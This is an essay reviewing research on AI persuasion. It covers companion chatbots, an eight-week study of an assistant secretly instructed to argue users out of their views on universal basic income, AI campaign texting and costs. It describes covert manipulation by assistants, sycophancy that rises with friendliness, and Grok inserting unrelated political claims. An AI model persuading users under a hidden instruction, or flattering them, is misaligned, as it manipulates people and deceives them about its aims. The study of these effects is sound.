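| Kirk and colleagues | Sadness at parting, goodbyes | Set by the researchers | Whether AI is conscious |
| De Freitas and colleagues | None beyond a 15-minute chat | Seconds after saying goodbye | None about the wider world |
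| Yazan and colleagues | None beyond one conversation | Not an outcome | Confidence in experts, budget decision |

The only change of belief that Kirk and colleagues report is about AI itself. After a month, people who had a friendly version believed more strongly that AI is really conscious than those who had a cold version, by 5 points. A single conversation had no such effect. The friendly model talked as if it had feelings, though nobody had argued that AI is conscious. People may therefore come to believe what a companion implies about itself more easily than they change their minds about an issue like taxes, because they have little other evidence about what their chatbot is like.

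People also follow advice from an AI they have only just met. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 75 per cent of those who talked to GPT-4o about a personal matter for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice. They had a problem and were looking for help, so they had little reason to resist. If three-quarters of people follow such advice without being attached to the AI, attachment can't add much to this kind of influence. Any large effect of attachment would have to appear with unwelcome or burdensome requests.

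*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests that long use of a chatbot isn't enough by itself to change political opinions, though that experiment used an everyday assistant and not a companion. Attachment may be more useful for getting people to act. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with how far their opinions moved (0.85), but not with whether they signed (−0.16). If facts don't get people to sign, a request from a companion they don't want to let down may have more influence.

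Kirk and colleagues ran a month-long experiment that could test whether a friendlier AI gains more influence over people. They randomly assigned how friendly each participant's AI was, and every week participants discussed with it a moral dilemma and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. A difference in donations or moral views between the groups would show whether friendliness had an effect, but the researchers left those results for a separate paper.

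The friendlier versions may be less persuasive than one might expect, because they were also more sycophantic, meaning that they told people what they wanted to hear. As Kirk and colleagues made the model friendlier, its sycophancy score on standard tests rose from 37 per cent at the coldest setting to 89 per cent at the warmest. To change someone's mind, a companion would first have to disagree with them, which a sycophantic one is less likely to do. It could still make people surer of what they already believe, or encourage a plan they already have, as the Replika companion did in the assassination case.

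## Influence over weeks of ordinary use

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss the subject the AI will argue about, but in ordinary life somebody has to bring the subject up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a general AI assistant for everyday use. For some of them, the assistant covertly argued for one side of a political question whenever a conversation offered an opening. After eight weeks, this had about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation.

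### An assistant with a hidden opinion

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The assistant worked much like ChatGPT or Claude: it could search the web and write code, and people could import their preferences from an AI they already used. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to use it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during those weeks.

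In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against whatever view they already held on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone without conditions. A control group of 1,106 used the assistant without the instruction. The other 632 also used it without the instruction, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

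The secret instruction allowed the assistant to mention basic income only if the conversation already touched on something like jobs, money or taxes. The assistant was to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation.

| Shift towards the AI's side | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
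| In a hypothetical vote on paying adults $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation moved people by about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, similar to the results of other typed experiments, while the hidden persuasion moved them by about 1 point. The confidence interval for the hidden persuasion's effect runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 standard deviations, and weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

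### Why the effect was so small

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the first group to come across the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on its home page. Even so, 40 per cent of the people whose assistant had the secret instruction never saw it mention basic income. The subject came up in about 3.4 per cent of that whole group's conversations.

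Other political subjects would probably have been harder to work into conversations. Immigration came up in 0.3 per cent of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04 per cent. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, although the midterms were weeks away.

How rarely the argument came up explains only part of the result. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase, as researchers do when canvassers reach only some of the voters on their list, gives 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations among the people it reached. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to make the argument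 heard it more than twice as often as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

The mentions were also brief. Sentences naming basic income totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and they appeared in the middle of a discussion of something else. Their effect may also have faded quickly. Among people who had given the assistant an opening within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

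In an earlier test on the same platform, in July, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, so the subject was certain to come up. The assistant had a secret instruction to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health, and it gave others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. That is five times the effect of the eight weeks on opinions about basic income, though the ratio is rough because the topics differed.

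None of these AIs had a body, so the lack of one can't explain why the open conversation was ten times as persuasive as the hidden mentions. The main difference was whether people had a sustained conversation with the AI about the subject. This supports Simon's view that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. A body might still have made every version more persuasive, but this experiment couldn't test that.

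A company could tell its assistant to raise politics more often, but people might notice. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and it soon made the news. Even the restrained assistant's users were slightly more likely than the control group to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, by about 0.1 standard deviations in each case. They didn't use it any less during the experiment, but that may be because the researchers were paying them.

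### Whether familiarity helps

The experiment leaves open whether familiarity helps a persuader. People used the assistant as a tool, and a rise in trust of 0.15 points is far from the bond that some users form with a companion chatbot. An assistant that seldom raises a subject also has few chances to influence users' views on it, however much they trust the assistant.

The open conversation can't show how much familiarity adds to persuasion either, because people had it with a separate chatbot in the survey, not with the assistant they had been using for three months. Researchers could measure this by having the long-used assistant argue openly with some people while a new chatbot makes the same case to others.

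The hidden persuasion moved people who had trusted the assistant beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021. This is a slight hint that trust helped, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the payments kept people talking to the assistant. On the other hand, participants knew they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive material. A company willing to retrain its model could also probably persuade people more effectively than the experiment did with one added instruction.

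### Would a body get more attention?

A canvasser is harder to ignore than an app, because anyone who opens the door has to say something, even if it's only "no, thank you". People can ignore a notification without deciding to. In the experiments on asking strangers for favours, asking in person probably worked better partly because some emails were never opened.

Reading (b), that AI persuades less than a physically present human, could therefore be true of a whole campaign even if AI is more persuasive once a conversation starts. The canvasser's body would then matter mainly because it gets the conversation started.

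People also seem readier to discuss politics with those they know than with a machine. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered voters. To learn about candidates, 62 per cent were likely to rely on discussions with friends, family or colleagues, and 15 per cent on a chatbot. A colleague can also bring up an election unprompted, whereas an assistant that did so when asked for a recipe would seem to be malfunctioning. But this advantage comes from the relationship at least as much as from the body, since friends can also raise politics by text.

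Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, quotes the head of a texting company, who says that campaigns turned to texts partly because people had grown suspicious of strangers at the door. He has a product to sell, but a canvasser's physical presence can't help persuade people who won't open the door.

A person can also get someone's attention and then let an AI do the persuading. A strategist told Javaid that in almost all AI texting campaigns, a human writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. A canvasser could similarly start a conversation at the door and let an AI continue it by text.

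### What a conversation costs

Getting attention accounts for nearly all the cost of persuading someone with AI. In their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues tried three ways of getting Americans to talk to a political chatbot and compared them with a video advertisement. They calculated the cost of persuading one voter like this:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per conversation or view ÷ lasting effect

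In one survey experiment, a conversation still raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points a month later. That is about five more supporters per 100 conversations, so at $3.68 per conversation, each additional supporter costs about $74.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
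| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

Running the language model cost about 5 cents per conversation. In the first method, the other $3.63 went to advertising, so a cheaper model would save almost nothing. A more persuasive model could save a lot. The newer models that Chen, Kalla and Le tested had about 1.5 times the immediate effect of the 2025 chatbot on the same tuition policy. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the $74 would fall to about $49.

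The comparison with video depends on assumptions that favour the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain outside an experiment, where nobody has to pay attention. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the calculation uses the lowest, 1 per cent, and assumes that the chatbot would lose none of its effect. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods.

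The video advertisement is also not equivalent to a conversation in person, so these estimates don't show whether AI is cheaper than canvassing. Fortune (2025) reported that America PAC had spent $4.3 million on canvassing by a week before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. At $3.68 each, that would pay for nearly 1.2 million chatbot conversations. But if one person in a hundred accepted the invitation, the group would have to invite almost 120 million people to have that many conversations, and Wisconsin has about six million.

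### AI texting in the 2026 campaigns

Political campaigns now use two-way AI texting on a large scale. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), AI systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One candidate for Congress in West Virginia used them despite calling himself "personally pretty against AI."

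In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, a group called Defend Our Courts supported Chris Taylor by using an AI assistant to text voters the group had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that this took less than three weeks. The firm Vector Political told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

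The Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025) offers a rough comparison with human outreach through the party's own count for the previous year's Wisconsin race. The party combined canvassing and phone calls, so its figures can't show how much visiting voters in person helped.

| Outreach | Attempts | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ad offering $1 to chat with an AI | 8,253 people | 73 | 0.9% |
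| AI texts in Wisconsin, 2026 | Over 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 | about 0.9% |
| Vector Political's AI texts, 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 | 0.8–1.2% |
| Canvassing and calls in Wisconsin, 2025 | 661,330 | 25,605 | 3.9% |

These groups may count conversations differently, and all the campaign figures come from organisations that want their work to look effective. Still, about one in a hundred attempts by an AI led to a conversation, compared with about four in a hundred by human canvassers and callers.

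That gap could outweigh the AI's greater persuasiveness. In the typed contest, the AI moved people by 12.8 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. If those effects carried over, 100 attempts by AI would produce 0.9 × 12.8, or about 12 points of opinion change in total, and 100 human attempts would produce 3.9 × 6.9, or about 27. However, a human campaign would need many more staff, because an AI can text far more people than a canvasser can visit in the same time.

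The Wisconsin figures also do not show that the texts changed any votes. If each of the 10,000 conversations had the 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assume, the campaign would have gained about 500 votes, and Taylor won by a large margin. Messages can also have an effect without a conversation, but Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) suggests that this effect is small.

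Sending more texts won't necessarily solve the problem. One voter told Javaid that she gets up to five political texts a day and is "super, super annoyed" by them. The co-founder of a group that helps Democratic campaigns said texting worked until campaigns overused it.

### Companies that already have an audience

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people a message reaches usually matters more than its effect on each of them. Popular content can reach hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but it is rarely hundreds of times as persuasive.

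By that reasoning, the hidden assistant is more worrying than its tiny effect suggests. If open conversations move people by 0.36 standard deviations but reach only 1 per cent of voters, they shift average opinion by 0.0036 standard deviations. If the assistant moves its users by 0.034 and a quarter of voters use it, the shift is 0.0085, more than twice as large. The 0.0085 figure assumes that people use the assistant as often as the paid participants did, and the true effect of the hidden persuasion could be close to zero.

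A June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, cited in States United's *AI and Elections*, found that about half of US adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily, though no single company necessarily has that many users. A company with a popular assistant can reach its users without paying for advertisements or knocking on doors. But Velez and colleagues point out that it would have trouble keeping a political influence effort secret, because outsiders could repeatedly ask the assistant the same questions and check whether its answers had become more political.
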